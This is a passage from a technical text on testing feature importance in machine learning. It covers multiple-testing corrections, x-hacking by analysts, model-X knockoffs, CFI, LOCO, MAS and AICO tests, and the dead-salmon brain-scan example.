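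Molnar and colleagues used PIMP to show how false positives accumulate. Their target was

$$Y = 2X_1 + 2X_2^2 + \varepsilon,$$

with standard normal features and noise, and they added up to 998 useless features. For each number of features they drew two datasets, trained a random forest of 500 trees on one and ran the test on the other. The two real features passed every time. Without a correction, the number of useless features that passed grew considerably as the researchers added more. With the Bonferroni correction, which lowers the threshold to 0.05 divided by the number of features, it grew only modestly.

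Without the correction, an exact test would wrongly call about 50 of the 998 useless features significant. With the correction, the average would be 0.05 however many useless features were tested, so in theory there should have been no growth. The modest growth may mean that PIMP's smallest p-values are too small. The simulation also gives little evidence of how often the correction makes a test miss real features, because the two real features explain 12 of the target's 13 units of variance and almost any test would find them.

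Very small p-values depend heavily on the distribution the analyst fits in step 5. Suppose a feature's chance scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and its real score is 2.17. A normal distribution gives a p-value of 0.00005, which just passes the Bonferroni threshold for 1,000 features. A lognormal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation gives 0.0027, which fails. A hundred shuffles are too few to tell which distribution is right that far from the mean. The analyst could avoid assuming a distribution by counting shuffles instead, as in the HSIC test for dependence, but would have to retrain the forest 19,999 times to reach a p-value of 0.00005.

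### Five corrections

Suppose an analyst has tested ten features and sorted the p-values from smallest to largest. Six are below 0.05. The table gives the threshold for each p-value under four corrections.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg | Benjamini-Yekutieli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 | 0.0017 |
| 2 | 0.0055 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 | 0.0034 |
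| 3 | 0.009 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 | 0.0051 |
| 4 | 0.014 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 | 0.0068 |
| 5 | 0.022 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 | 0.0085 |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 | 0.0102 |
| 7 | 0.20 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 | 0.0120 |
| 8 | 0.35 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 | 0.0137 |
| 9 | 0.60 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 | 0.0154 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 | 0.0171 |
| **Findings** | 6 uncorrected | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 |

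The Bonferroni correction divides the level $\alpha$ by the number of tests $m$. It controls the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive. The probability that at least one useless feature passes is at most the sum of their individual probabilities of passing. Each passes with probability $\alpha/m$, and there are at most $m$ of them, so the sum is at most $\alpha$. This holds for any dependence between the tests. In this example, only the first feature passes.

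Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never selects fewer features. It compares the smallest p-value with $\alpha/m$, the next with $\alpha/(m-1)$, and so on, and stops at the first failure. In the example it accepts the feature with p-value 0.0055, because one feature has already passed and the threshold is now 0.05/9, and it stops at 0.009. The guarantee holds because, if $m_0$ of the features are useless, at least $m_0$ features remain when the first useless one is tested, so its threshold is at most $\alpha/m_0$. The probability that any of the $m_0$ useless features has a p-value below $\alpha/m_0$ is at most $\alpha$. There is therefore no statistical reason to prefer Bonferroni to Holm, although Bonferroni is easier to apply to confidence intervals.

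The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of false positives among the findings reported. It looks for the largest rank $k$ whose p-value satisfies

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,\alpha$$

and reports the first $k$ features. If the analyst reports the first five features, the cut-off is 0.022. Ten useless features would produce $10 \times 0.022 = 0.22$ false positives at that cut-off, which is 4.4 per cent of five findings. Adding the sixth feature would raise the estimate to 0.41 out of six, or 6.8 per cent, which is too many.

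A feature can pass this procedure even if its p-value is above its threshold. For two p-values, 0.040 and 0.045, the thresholds are 0.025 and 0.05. The larger p-value is below its threshold, so both features count as findings. Holm's procedure would stop at the smaller p-value and report neither.

Because the FDR is a share of all findings, adding features already known to matter makes it easier for others to pass. If the analyst added 15 of these with p-values near zero, the threshold for the p-value of 0.041 would rise from 0.030 to 0.042, and that feature would become a finding. The list of tested features should therefore include only those whose importance is in question.

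The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee covers independent tests and certain kinds of positive dependence. Importance scores may not meet either condition, since features in a forest compete for the same splits and a higher score for one can mean a lower score for another. The Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure allows any dependence, but it divides every threshold by $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/m$. This sum is 2.9 for ten tests, 4.5 for 50 and 7.5 for 1,000. In the example, the procedure leaves one finding, fewer than Holm's procedure does, even though Holm's controls the stricter error rate. It can find more than Holm's when many features have small p-values.

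Burk and colleagues recommend controlling the FDR in exploratory work and the family-wise error rate in confirmatory work, where avoiding false positives takes priority. A biologist choosing 20 genes for further experiments can usually accept one false positive among them. A regulator who will restrict the use of any feature found to drive lending decisions has more reason to use Holm's procedure.

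The Westfall-Young procedure also controls the family-wise error rate, but it measures the dependence between the tests instead of assuming the worst. It requires the shuffled scores themselves, so it can't be applied to the ten p-values. An analyst who has run PIMP already has these scores and can proceed as follows:

1. Put all scores on a common scale by subtracting each feature's average chance score and dividing by its standard deviation.
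2. For each shuffle of the target, record the highest score that any feature reached.
3. Call a feature important if its real score exceeds at least 95 per cent of these maxima.

If ten features are near-copies, the highest of their scores is hardly higher than any single one, so the procedure is hardly stricter than testing one feature. If the ten are independent, each has to pass at about 0.0051, close to the Bonferroni threshold of 0.005. A few hundred shuffles are enough even for 1,000 features, because the procedure only has to estimate where the top 5 per cent of the maxima begins. The guarantee is weaker when some features do matter, because it then holds only if the chance scores of useless features don't depend on the real ones. In a forest they might, since some splits that would otherwise use useless features use real ones instead.

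Boruta, a popular method for random forests, uses a similar idea. It adds a shuffled copy of every feature to the data, trains a forest, and compares each original feature with the best-scoring copy. After several runs, it keeps the features that score significantly higher. Degenhardt, Seifert and Szymczak (2017), in *Evaluation of variable selection methods for random forests and omics data sets*, compared Boruta with other methods on simulated data with 100 people and 5,000 features. Boruta found the most features that were related to the target. When no feature was related to the target, Vita was the most robust method. Vita estimates the chance scores from the features that score zero or below and needs no shuffled targets.

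Another method in that comparison kept every feature that scored higher with the real target than with any of 500 shuffled versions. A useless feature has about a 1 in 501 chance of passing this test, so 5,000 useless features would yield about ten false positives.

### What corrections cost and what they leave alone

A stricter threshold misses more real effects. For example, if a single one-sided test at the 0.05 level detects an effect 80 per cent of the time, and the test statistic is normally distributed, the test detects the effect only 27 per cent of the time after a Bonferroni correction for 50 features, and 8 per cent of the time after a correction for 1,000. Getting back to 80 per cent would take 2.5 times as many cases for 50 features and 3.6 times as many for 1,000, so the number of cases needed grows much more slowly than the number of tests. But many medical datasets can't be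 enlarged, and their analysts do better to test fewer features or groups of features.

Corrections limit only errors that arise by chance. Burk and colleagues also computed LOCO with a random forest on their simulated data, in which only $X_1$ and $X_3$ affect the target, and applied the Bonferroni correction. The useless features $X_2$ and $X_4$ had importances of only 0.002 and 0.004, compared with 0.75 and 0.50 for the real ones, yet their corrected p-values were about $2 \times 10^{-8}$ and $2 \times 10^{-33}$.

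These findings are very unlikely to be due to chance. A likely cause is the forest's default setting, which considers $\sqrt{p}$ of the $p$ features at each split, rounded down. That is two features out of four but only one out of three, so deleting any feature makes the forest choose its splits more randomly and predict slightly worse. No correction for multiple tests would remove this bias, and more data would only make the p-values smaller. It helps to report each importance next to its p-value and to decide beforehand how large an importance must be to matter.

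The same software can apply Benjamini-Hochberg or other corrections, but Burk and colleagues warn that only Bonferroni also adjusts the confidence bounds. With the others, a corrected p-value above 0.05 can appear next to an uncorrected interval that excludes zero.

### Comparisons that nobody counts

All five procedures need a complete list of tests, but much of the searching in an analysis is never listed. Someone who scrolls through 50 partial dependence plots and stops at the one with a striking bump has made 50 comparisons, although they computed no p-value. According to *To design interfaces for exploratory data analysis, we need theories* (2021), several computer scientists have argued that fast interactive software makes this problem more likely because it lets people look at more plots. In 2018 Zgraggen and colleagues gave 28 moderately experienced analysts such software and samples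 from a population whose true relations were known. More than 60 per cent of the insights the analysts reported were false.

To test a visual impression of a curve, the analyst trains 19 models on shuffled targets, draws the same curve for each, and mixes the real curve in among them. A colleague who has not seen the real curve then tries to pick it out. Guessing would succeed one time in 20, so a correct pick corresponds to a p-value of 0.05. This works for one plot chosen in advance. If the analyst chose the plot because it had the most striking bump of 50, the fair comparison is with the most striking of the 50 curves from each model trained on shuffled targets.

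Testing subgroups also quickly increases the number of comparisons. Testing 50 useless features separately in ten groups of patients requires 500 tests and produces about 25 false positives. If a report describes only the effect of cholesterol in women over 60, readers can't tell that 499 other tests were run.

Trying several models and explanation methods has a similar effect. Four models and three importance scores give a useless feature 12 chances to pass. If the 12 tests were independent and each had a 5 per cent false-positive rate, the feature would pass at least one of them 46 per cent of the time. The tests use the same data, so the true figure is between 5 and 46 per cent, and nobody can calculate it from the one result the analyst publishes.

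Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *X-Hacking*, measured how much freedom this gives an analyst who wants a particular explanation. On each of 23 datasets, they trained a random forest with default settings and noted the feature with the highest SHAP importance. They then spent one hour running software that automatically tries many models, and looked for more accurate models in which that feature was no longer among the top three. They found none for about a third of the datasets, while for a similar share almost every more accurate model qualified. In data on heart disease, some of the more accurate models reversed the apparent direction of height's effect.

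A search aimed directly at the desired explanation was faster, succeeding within an hour on 15 of the 23 datasets and in under six minutes on 14 of those. An analyst could defend each of these models by pointing out that it predicts better than the default forest.

Sharma and colleagues attribute this freedom to features that share information, and conclude that manipulation must reduce accuracy if all features are independent. That is true only for models close to the best possible accuracy. For example, suppose the target is $X_1 + X_2$ plus noise, and the two features are independent with equal variance. A model that uses only $X_1$ is exactly as accurate as one that uses only $X_2$, but they rank the features in opposite orders. Using a well-tuned model as the baseline, instead of a default forest, would therefore leave less room for choosing an explanation.

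The choice of software may also matter. In *Equally Good, Yet Different*, Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026) compared two programs for automatic model selection, AutoGluon and H2O, on 28 datasets. For each program, they collected the models with nearly the best performance and found the feature that was in the top $k$ for the largest share of them. Their score is 1 minus this share, so 0.6 means that no feature is in the top $k$ for more than 40 per cent of the models. AutoGluon's scores were close to 0 for most datasets when the researchers allowed only small differences in performance. H2O's were markedly higher and varied more.

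Woźnica and colleagues infer that H2O's users face a considerably higher risk than AutoGluon's of choosing an explanation to suit themselves. Part of the difference may come from the measurements, because they used permutation importance for all of AutoGluon's models but used the network weights for H2O's neural networks. A score of 0 is also less reassuring than they suggest, because it means that all the models agree on at least one feature, and an analyst could still pick a model to promote or hide any of the others.

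### Plans, fresh data and common practice

A plan written before the analysis makes it possible to count the comparisons. It should name the features, subgroups, model, importance score and correction, and say what the analyst will do if the model predicts badly. Sharma and colleagues consider such plans valuable if they are detailed enough to cover the models and settings that automatic software might try. *VizRec* (2018), a paper on software that recommends plots, covers the case where the analyst can't know beforehand exactly which plots to test. The analyst fixes a set of $M$ possible plots, then uses the level $\alpha/M$ to test whichever ones turn out to be interesting. For all single curves and two-feature plots of 50 features, $M$ is 1,275, so with $\alpha = 0.05$ the level is about 0.00004. $M$ has to include the plots that the analyst never drew, because earlier results influenced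 which ones were drawn.

Reserving fresh data for testing lets the analyst explore the rest freely. Suppose a study has 1,000 features. The analyst explores half the cases, picks ten features, and tests only those on the other half. The Bonferroni threshold is then 0.005 instead of 0.00005, however much unrecorded searching the analyst did in the first half. The split modestly reduces the chance of detecting a real effect, because each stage has a smaller sample. If the full data would reveal an effect 80 per cent of the time after correcting for 1,000 tests, that effect has about an 85 per cent chance of reaching the top ten in the first half and a 78 per cent chance of passing in the second, or 66 per cent overall. If the test fails and the analyst returns to the first half to pick ten more features, the number of tests to correct for grows again.

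Analysts who have already tried many models can report all of them. *Paths Explored, Paths Omitted, Paths Obscured* (2019) describes this as multiverse analysis, which means running every reasonable version of an analysis and interpreting the results together. Sharma and colleagues suggest that reviewers with access to the data do a similar check by training many plausible models, drawing a histogram of the feature's importance across them, and seeing where the published value falls. A value far in the tail would be consistent with selective reporting but wouldn't prove it, since an honest analyst may have had a good reason to choose an unusual model.

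No survey seems to count how often published explanations include a correction for multiple testing. Molnar and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, people often ignore the multiple-testing problem in practice, and they cite two exceptions. The original PIMP paper used the uncorrected 0.05 threshold to select from 500 simulated features. Of these, 488 were useless, so about 24 useless features would pass. This did no harm there, because the aim was better prediction and the forest's error rate fell from 35 to 25 per cent, but it would be a poor way to compile a list of discoveries.

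*Cancer Stem Cell Markers*, a study of ovarian cancer, measured each feature's PFI 5,100 times, by shuffling the feature 30 times for each of many trained models. It called a feature important if the scores exceeded the no-effect value of 1 with $p < 0.01$. The description of this test mentions no correction for the number of features. A correction would not have been enough, because 5,100 measurements on the same patients are far from independent. If the scores had a standard deviation of 0.03, a test that treated them as independent would find an average of 1.001 significant.

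Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues (2026) followed better practice in *SeqMaestro*, which searched DNA and RNA sequences for features that predict biological processes. They adjusted the p-values across all candidate features, including those that their final models dropped, and checked the results on held-out sequences. In one application, their models predicted where the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA pauses, and the base G just before the pause site stood out as a predictor. Inserting a G-free stretch near the start of a human gene almost completely abolished pausing there, and turning the stretch around, which restored the Gs, brought the pausing back. This experiment is much stronger evidence than the adjusted p-values, because with about 500,000 sites in the data, even a trivial association would have remained significant after correction.

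## Selecting dependent features with a controlled false discovery rate

Correcting for multiple tests limits how often useless features pass by chance, but it doesn't help if the test measures the wrong property. In the flood example, the upper river gauge has a permutation feature importance (PFI) of 0.45, although it adds nothing for someone who already has the lower gauge's reading. With enough data, that score will be significant at any threshold, including Bonferroni's. The finding is correct about the model, but it is a false discovery for a scientist who wants to know which measurements carry their own information about floods.

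Testing each feature's correlation with the target has the same fault. Rainfall would pass such a test, although it is correlated with damage only through the gauges. Candès, Fan and colleagues point out in *Panning for Gold* (2016) that these tests can also miss features that matter. For example, if the target is 1 exactly when two coin tosses differ, each toss alone is unrelated to the target, although together they determine it.

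Geneticists sometimes defend these indirect findings because a useless genetic variant that is selected usually lies close to a useful one. Candès and colleagues agree that this is helpful, but say the discovery is then a region of the genome, so an error rate calculated for single variants no longer describes it.

### Conditional independence as the null hypothesis

The null hypothesis for a scientist's question is conditional independence:

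$$Y \perp X_j \mid X_{-j}.$$

This means $X_j$ adds no information about the target once the other features are known. In the flood example, rainfall and the upper gauge are null features and the lower gauge is not. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of null features among those selected.

If two thermometers always agree, each is null given the other, so a perfect test of single features would select neither.

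Conditional feature importance (CFI) suits this null hypothesis because a null feature $X_j$ has an expected CFI of zero under any fixed model, even a bad one. Replacing $X_j$ with a draw from its distribution given the other features preserves its relation to those features and to the target, so the expected loss does not change. A useful feature can also have a CFI of zero if the model ignores it. A better model therefore helps a CFI test find more of the useful features, but the test's false-positive rate depends on how closely the replacements follow the conditional distribution.

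Standard p-values for this null hypothesis can be badly wrong when there are many features. Candès and colleagues simulated 500 cases with 200 features and a target set by coin toss. The usual logistic-regression p-value for a feature fell below 0.05 in 17 per cent of the simulations and below 0.001 in 1.5 per cent. A similar simulation with 5,000 cases and 2,000 independent features gave nearly the same error rates. Applying the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to such p-values would not control the FDR.

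### Knockoffs, step by step

Candès and colleagues avoid p-values altogether. Their method, Model-X knockoffs, compares each feature with an artificial copy:

1. Create a copy $\tilde X_j$ of every feature without looking at the target. Swapping any set $S$ of features with their copies must leave the joint distribution unchanged:

$$(X, \tilde X)_{\text{swap}(S)} \overset{d}{=} (X, \tilde X).$$

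2. Train one model on all $2p$ columns and record the importance $Z_j$ of each feature and $\tilde Z_j$ of its copy. For a lasso, these can be the absolute values of the coefficients.
3. Compute the difference $W_j = Z_j - \tilde Z_j$.
4. For a target FDR of $q$, find the smallest threshold $t > 0$ that satisfies

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q,$$

and select every feature with $W_j \ge t$. This is the knockoff+ rule.

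The swap property distinguishes knockoffs from the shuffled copies that Boruta uses. Suppose blood pressure depends on weight but not on waist, and weight and waist have a correlation of 0.9. Waist still predicts blood pressure through its correlation with weight, but a shuffled copy does not, so waist could easily score higher than its copy. A knockoff of waist also has a correlation of 0.9 with weight, so waist and its knockoff are equally good substitutes for weight and equally likely to get the higher score.

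For null features, the signs of the differences therefore behave like independent tosses of a fair coin. A null feature's difference is as likely to be below $-t$ as above $t$, so the number of differences below $-t$ estimates the number of false positives among those above $t$.

Suppose 14 features have the differences 6.0, 5.5, 5.1, 4.6, 4.0, 3.3, −2.9, 2.5, 2.2, 1.9, 1.6, −1.2, 0.8 and −0.7. The table gives the ratio for several thresholds.

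| Threshold | Features at or above it | Features at or below its negative | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 5 | 0 | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| 3.3 | 6 | 0 | 1/6 = 0.17 |
| 2.9 | 6 | 1 | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| 1.6 | 10 | 1 | 2/10 = 0.20 |
| 1.2 | 10 | 2 | 3/10 = 0.30 |
| 0.7 | 11 | 3 | 4/11 = 0.36 |

With a target of 0.2, the smallest qualifying threshold is 1.6, which selects ten features. With a target of 0.1, no threshold qualifies, so the analyst selects no features.

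The numerator is at least 1, so a target of 0.1 requires at least 10 selected features, or at least 20 if one negative difference is as large in magnitude as the threshold. If only five features matter, any selection at this target must include at least five useless ones, so knockoff+ will usually select nothing.

Leaving out the 1 removes the minimum, and in the example it would select the ten features at a target of 0.1. But this version guarantees only that

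$$E\left[\frac{\text{false selections}}{\text{selections} + 1/q}\right] \le q.$$

With $q = 0.1$ and ten selections every time, the bound would allow an average of two false ones, or 20 per cent.

Strong dependence also reduces the power of knockoffs, because the swap property limits how different a copy can be from its original. If weight and waist are equally correlated with their own copies, that correlation must be at least 0.8, so a model can hardly distinguish a useful feature from its copy. For independent features, the correlation can be zero.

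Candès and colleagues also describe a version with p-values, the conditional randomisation test. It draws a new column for one feature from its distribution given the others, recomputes the importance, and repeats this many times. It can detect more than knockoffs can, but very small p-values again require thousands of repetitions for each feature, usually with a new model each time, whereas knockoffs need one model in total. In data on Crohn's disease, knockoffs gave twice as many discoveries as the original analysis. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applies them to features inside a language model.

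### When the feature distribution is wrong

Model-X knockoffs assume nothing about how the target depends on the features, but they require the analyst to know the joint distribution of the features. This trade-off is reasonable in genetics, where researchers have good models of how variants occur together and can estimate them from the many genomes that lack disease records. It is much less reasonable for a hospital table with 50 loosely related measurements.

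Barber, Candès and Samworth (2018), in *Robust inference with knockoffs*, prove that the FDR can rise in proportion to the errors in the estimated distribution of each feature given the others. For example, if imperfect copies make a null feature score higher than its copy 60 per cent of the time, there are 1.5 false positives for every large negative difference among the null features, so a target of 0.1 can produce an actual rate of 0.15. Their bounds describe the worst case, so the actual rate may be much lower.

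*ARK* (2023) identifies two important assumptions behind this result. The analyst must learn the feature distribution from data not used to select features, and the error in the learned distribution must vanish as the sample grows. An analyst with a single small dataset may satisfy neither. *Knockoffs for the mass* (2018), however, calls the procedure remarkably robust, partly because common ways of fitting a distribution minimise this kind of error.

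The usual shortcut, matching only the means and covariances of the features, can fail. Suppose $X_1$ is symmetric about zero, $X_2 = X_1^2$ plus a little noise, and the target depends only on $X_2$. Then $X_1$ is null, but a flexible model can use its square as a substitute for $X_2$. Because the two features have zero covariance, the shortcut can produce a copy of $X_1$ that is unrelated to $X_2$. $X_1$ will then tend to get a higher importance score than its copy, and collecting more cases will make this false finding more likely.

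Converting the features to normal scores first, as *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* proposes, gives valid knockoffs if a Gaussian copula describes the dependence. It wouldn't help here, because a Gaussian copula cannot represent a parabolic relationship.

Wen, Ren and Zou (2026), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate via Model-Agnostic Importance Measures*, tested the shortcut in a simulation with 600 cases, 100 features and a target FDR of 20 per cent. With normally distributed features, it kept the FDR between 8 and 13 per cent. With heavy-tailed features, which take extreme values more often, the FDR rose from 8 per cent without dependence to 30 per cent at the strongest dependence they tried.

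### Tests based on CFI and LOCO

*Testing Conditional Independence in Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Watson and Wright, 2019) turns CFI into a test called conditional predictive impact. The analyst trains one model on the original features, replaces one feature in the test cases with its knockoff, and subtracts each case's original loss from its new loss. If the feature is null, the original and the knockoff are interchangeable, so the differences are symmetric about zero.

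A one-sided t-test can then check whether the average difference is positive. If 400 test cases have an average difference of 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.6, the standard error is 0.03 and the p-value is about 0.048. The analyst repeats this test for every feature and corrects the p-values with Holm's or the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. Unlike knockoff+, this method can identify a single important feature.

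The test works with any learning algorithm, loss function and valid knockoff sampler, and Burk and colleagues also offer a version that samples with random forests. A bad sampler can produce false findings, but only for features that the model uses, because replacing a feature that the model ignores doesn't change its predictions.

A test based on leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) importance requires training $p + 1$ models for $p$ features, one with all the features and one more for each feature left out. With five-fold cross-validation, testing 300 features requires 1,505 models.

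LOCO also has a statistical problem, because its test statistic does not follow a normal distribution when a feature is null. The best model with a null feature and the best model without it are the same function. As the two fitted models approach that function, the difference in loss shrinks to zero for every case, and so does its standard error. The test statistic is the ratio of the difference to its standard error, so it then depends on small leftover differences between the models.

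In *AICO*, Giesecke, Horel and Jirachotkulthorn (2026) suggest such differences as a plausible reason for false findings with neural networks trained to classify simulated cases. LOCO marked useless features as significant in 33 of 70 tests at the 1 per cent level.

The remedy is to measure the two models' errors on different halves of the test data. The difference then has ordinary sampling variation even when the models are identical, but power falls greatly. In the blood-pressure example where weight and waist both matter, weight has a LOCO score of 0.19. If the noise in blood pressure has variance 1 and there are 1,000 test cases, this score is about 6.6 standard errors above zero when both models use all the cases, but only 1.9 when they use separate halves.

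### Replacing a feature with a constant

Wen and colleagues propose a cheaper procedure called MAS, short for Model-Agnostic Selection with agent-X importance. It replaces a feature with a constant instead of retraining the model or drawing knockoffs. For features scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, they recommend the constant 1.645. The procedure is:

1. Divide the data into five parts. For each part, train a model on the other four.
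2. For each feature, split the part at random into two halves. Compute the model's error on one half with the feature set to the constant, and subtract its ordinary error on the other half.
3. Average these differences over the five parts. Multiply the average by the error that the models make on all cases when the feature is constant, which gives more weight to useful features.
4. Select features with the same symmetry rule as knockoffs, but without the added 1.

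Step 2 needs a new split for each feature because a shared split would give all null features almost the same score. Setting a null feature to a constant should leave the error unchanged, so its score is only the difference between the errors on the two halves. Wen and colleagues saw the effect of a shared split when they applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to ordinary LOCO tests and it selected either nothing or nearly everything.

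MAS controls the FDR only approximately, in large samples with many strongly relevant features. Without the added 1, it is unsuitable for testing whether any feature matters. If no feature matters, the score furthest from zero is positive about half the time, and the rule then selects at least that feature, so the FDR would be at least about 50 per cent, whatever the target.

The first simulations used a linear target and 300 features, with a correlation of 0.6 between neighbouring features. Wen and colleagues used the lasso for both methods and set the target FDR to 20 per cent. Power is the share of relevant features found.

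| Relevant features | Cases | MAS: FDR | MAS: power | Knockoffs: FDR | Knockoffs: power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400 | 20.3% | 94.0% | 2.5% | 26.9% |
| 5% | 1,000 | 19.5% | 100% | 17.8% | 99.0% |
| 20% | 400 | 14.2% | 8.5% | 0.3% | 6.5% |
| 20% | 700 | 19.8% | 39.5% | 12.6% | 86.0% |

MAS did far better than knockoffs when few features mattered and data were scarce, but far worse when many features mattered and there were 700 cases. In another simulation, with 250 features, MAS found 65 per cent of the relevant ones. A version that used LOCO scores found 1 per cent and took more than 100 times as long.

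In the heavy-tailed simulation, the FDR of MAS stayed close to 20 per cent, while that of knockoffs reached 30 per cent. The power of MAS depends heavily on the model. At the strongest dependence in that simulation, it was 46 per cent with boosted trees and 78 per cent with a combination of three kinds of model. With random forests on a linear target, MAS found 23 per cent of the relevant features when there were 100 features and less than 1 per cent when there were 200.

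Wen and colleagues also looked for mutations that make HIV resistant to any of seven drugs, and checked the results against a list of known resistance mutations. MAS and knockoffs controlled the FDR better than two competing methods. MAS had similar power to knockoffs and varied less between drugs.

### Extrapolation caused by the constant

Setting a feature to a constant, regardless of the other features, can create unrealistic cases. For two normal features with a correlation of 0.9, setting one to 1.645 puts 65 per cent of the cases outside the ellipse that holds 99 per cent of the real ones. An ordinary shuffle puts 35 per cent outside, so MAS extrapolates more than PFI.

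Wen and colleagues prove that a null feature has a score of zero under the best possible model, whose predictions do not depend on that feature. For the guarantee to hold, the fitted model's predictions must also not depend on it at the altered cases, where there may be few or no training data. The predictions of Hooker and Mentch's forests changed with a useless correlated feature away from the data, so MAS would probably select that feature.

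Wen and colleagues address the problem only indirectly, noting that a large constant magnifies the model's errors. With 400 cases and a fifth of the features relevant, raising the constant from 1 to 2.33 increased the FDR from 10 to 22.5 per cent. But those simulations used the lasso, which extrapolates linearly and so suits a linear target. In the simulations with more flexible models, the dependence setting did not exceed 0.6, so they provide little evidence about what happens when a forest is fitted to features with a correlation of 0.9.

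The theory permits any replacement made without looking at the target, so an analyst could replace the feature with its mean given the other features rather than with a constant. This would keep the cases realistic but remove much of the method's advantage. In the blood-pressure example, weight's score before the weighting in step 3 is 3.7 with the constant, but it would be 0.19 with the conditional mean, the same as its LOCO score. The larger score comes from changing weight without changing waist, so it is justified only if the model extrapolates correctly.

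### A significance test for one fitted model

AICO (Add-In Covariates) also replaces a feature with a constant, but its null hypothesis is about the fitted model rather than the data. Under this null, which Giesecke and colleagues describe as "model-relative", replacing the feature does not increase the model's loss for the median case.

The test takes an existing model and replaces one feature's value in each test case. By default, a continuous feature takes its average in the training data, and a categorical feature takes the most common value other than the case's own. The analyst then counts the cases whose loss increases. If the null hypothesis is true, each case has at most a 50 per cent chance of an increase. With 100 test cases, 59 or more increases give a p-value of at most 0.044. Giesecke and colleagues add a random decision at the boundary so that the false-positive rate can be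 exactly 5 per cent.

The upper river gauge shows how the two kinds of null hypothesis differ. If the noise in flood damage has variance 1, replacing the upper reading with its average increases the model's loss in about 56 per cent of cases, so the gauge will be significant under AICO given enough test cases. This result is correct, because the model predicts better with the reading than without it, but the gauge is still null in the data. AICO tests nearly the same property that PFI measures, and also gives a p-value.

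Because the test uses the median, it can also miss features that matter only to a minority. Suppose a blood measurement changes the model's prediction only above a dangerous level that 10% of patients reach. Replacing the measurement with an average value leaves the predictions for the other 90% unchanged, so the test will not find the feature significant, however much it affects the predictions for the 10%.

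In the main simulation, Giesecke and colleagues trained neural networks on a million cases with 19 features, 12 of which affected the target. AICO, LOCO and two tests that resample features conditionally found all 12 in each of ten trials. AICO selected none of the other seven features and was more than a thousand times faster than the next fastest test.

The comparison with knockoffs is less informative. To select any features at FDR targets of 5 and 1 per cent, knockoff+ would have to select at least 20 and 100 respectively, and there were only 19 to choose from. The knockoff runs did select features, so they can't have used knockoff+ with those targets. Their false selections are therefore little evidence of how knockoff+, the version with the FDR guarantee, would perform.

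AICO can also extrapolate, a problem Giesecke and colleagues examine directly. In 2,000 trials at the 5 per cent level, AICO selected two useless features with a correlation of 0.85 about 118 times each, and every other useless feature at most twice. They attribute some of these false selections to unrealistic cases. Replacing each continuous feature with its conditional mean and averaging the three best of five networks substantially reduced the false selections. The conditional mean is therefore a better choice than the default when features are dependent.

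The test suits an auditor who wants to know what a deployed model uses. In data on 30,000 credit-card holders in Taiwan, the customer's sex was a significant predictor of default, with a p-value of about $10^{-37}$. However, its median effect was only 0.002, compared with 0.150 for the most recent repayment status. None of the six monthly bill amounts was significant, but bills may still be informative, because the test replaces one amount at a time and leaves the other five in the model.

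### Choosing a procedure

| Procedure | Null hypothesis concerns | Main assumption | Models to train for $p$ features | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knockoff+ | The data | Known joint distribution of the features | 1, with $2p$ columns | No findings unless at least $1/q$ features pass; low for near-duplicates |
| Conditional predictive impact | The data | A valid knockoff sampler | 1 | Can find a single feature; low for near-duplicates |
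| LOCO test with split data | The data | Full and reduced models both close to the best possible | $p + 1$ | Low, because splitting adds noise |
| MAS | The data, if the model is right at the altered cases | An accurate model and many strongly relevant features | 5, with five parts | High when few features matter and the model is good |
| AICO | The fitted model | Independent test cases | None beyond the existing model | High for features that affect most cases; can miss those that affect a minority |

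The number of features likely to matter helps decide which method to use. For a table of ten medical measurements, knockoff+ at a target of 0.1 could select either all ten or none, so conditional predictive impact with Holm's correction is the better option. For thousands of genetic variants with a well-studied distribution, knockoffs need only one model and no p-values. MAS is more attractive when the target is easy to predict and the features are hard to model but not strongly dependent.

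Analysts can test near-duplicate features together, because Watson and Wright's test also works on groups of features. The café owner can replace both thermometer readings with a matching pair of new ones and get a single p-value for temperature.

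## The same three problems inside neural networks

Besides changing a model's inputs, researchers study the internal parts of neural networks, where poor generalisation, dependence and uncounted tests cause the same trouble.

A neural network computes its output in layers, and its activations are the numbers each layer produces for a given input. A probe is a small model, usually linear, that researchers train to predict a property of the input from the activations, such as whether a film review is positive. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations as a sum of learned directions, called features, of which only a few out of many are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature stands for a single concept. Ablation means switching off part of a network, or replacing that part's output, to see how the network's behaviour changes.

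### A dead salmon in a brain scanner

Neuroscientists had a similar problem earlier. A typical brain scan consists of about 130,000 small volumes called voxels, and the standard analysis tests each one for a response to a task. For *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotions the people were feeling.

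Of the 8,064 voxels in the search area, 16 were significant at $p < 0.001$, including a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity. With this many tests, chance alone should produce about eight. False positives also tend to cluster, because the standard processing blends each voxel with its neighbours. When the researchers controlled either the family-wise error rate or the false discovery rate (FDR), no voxel was significant, even at a level of 0.25.

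In the journal version, Bennett and colleagues also counted how often other researchers made such corrections. In 2008, 193 of 260 brain-imaging studies in the journal *NeuroImage* made them, but only 9 of 42 presenters at one conference poster session did. All the major software packages offered the corrections.

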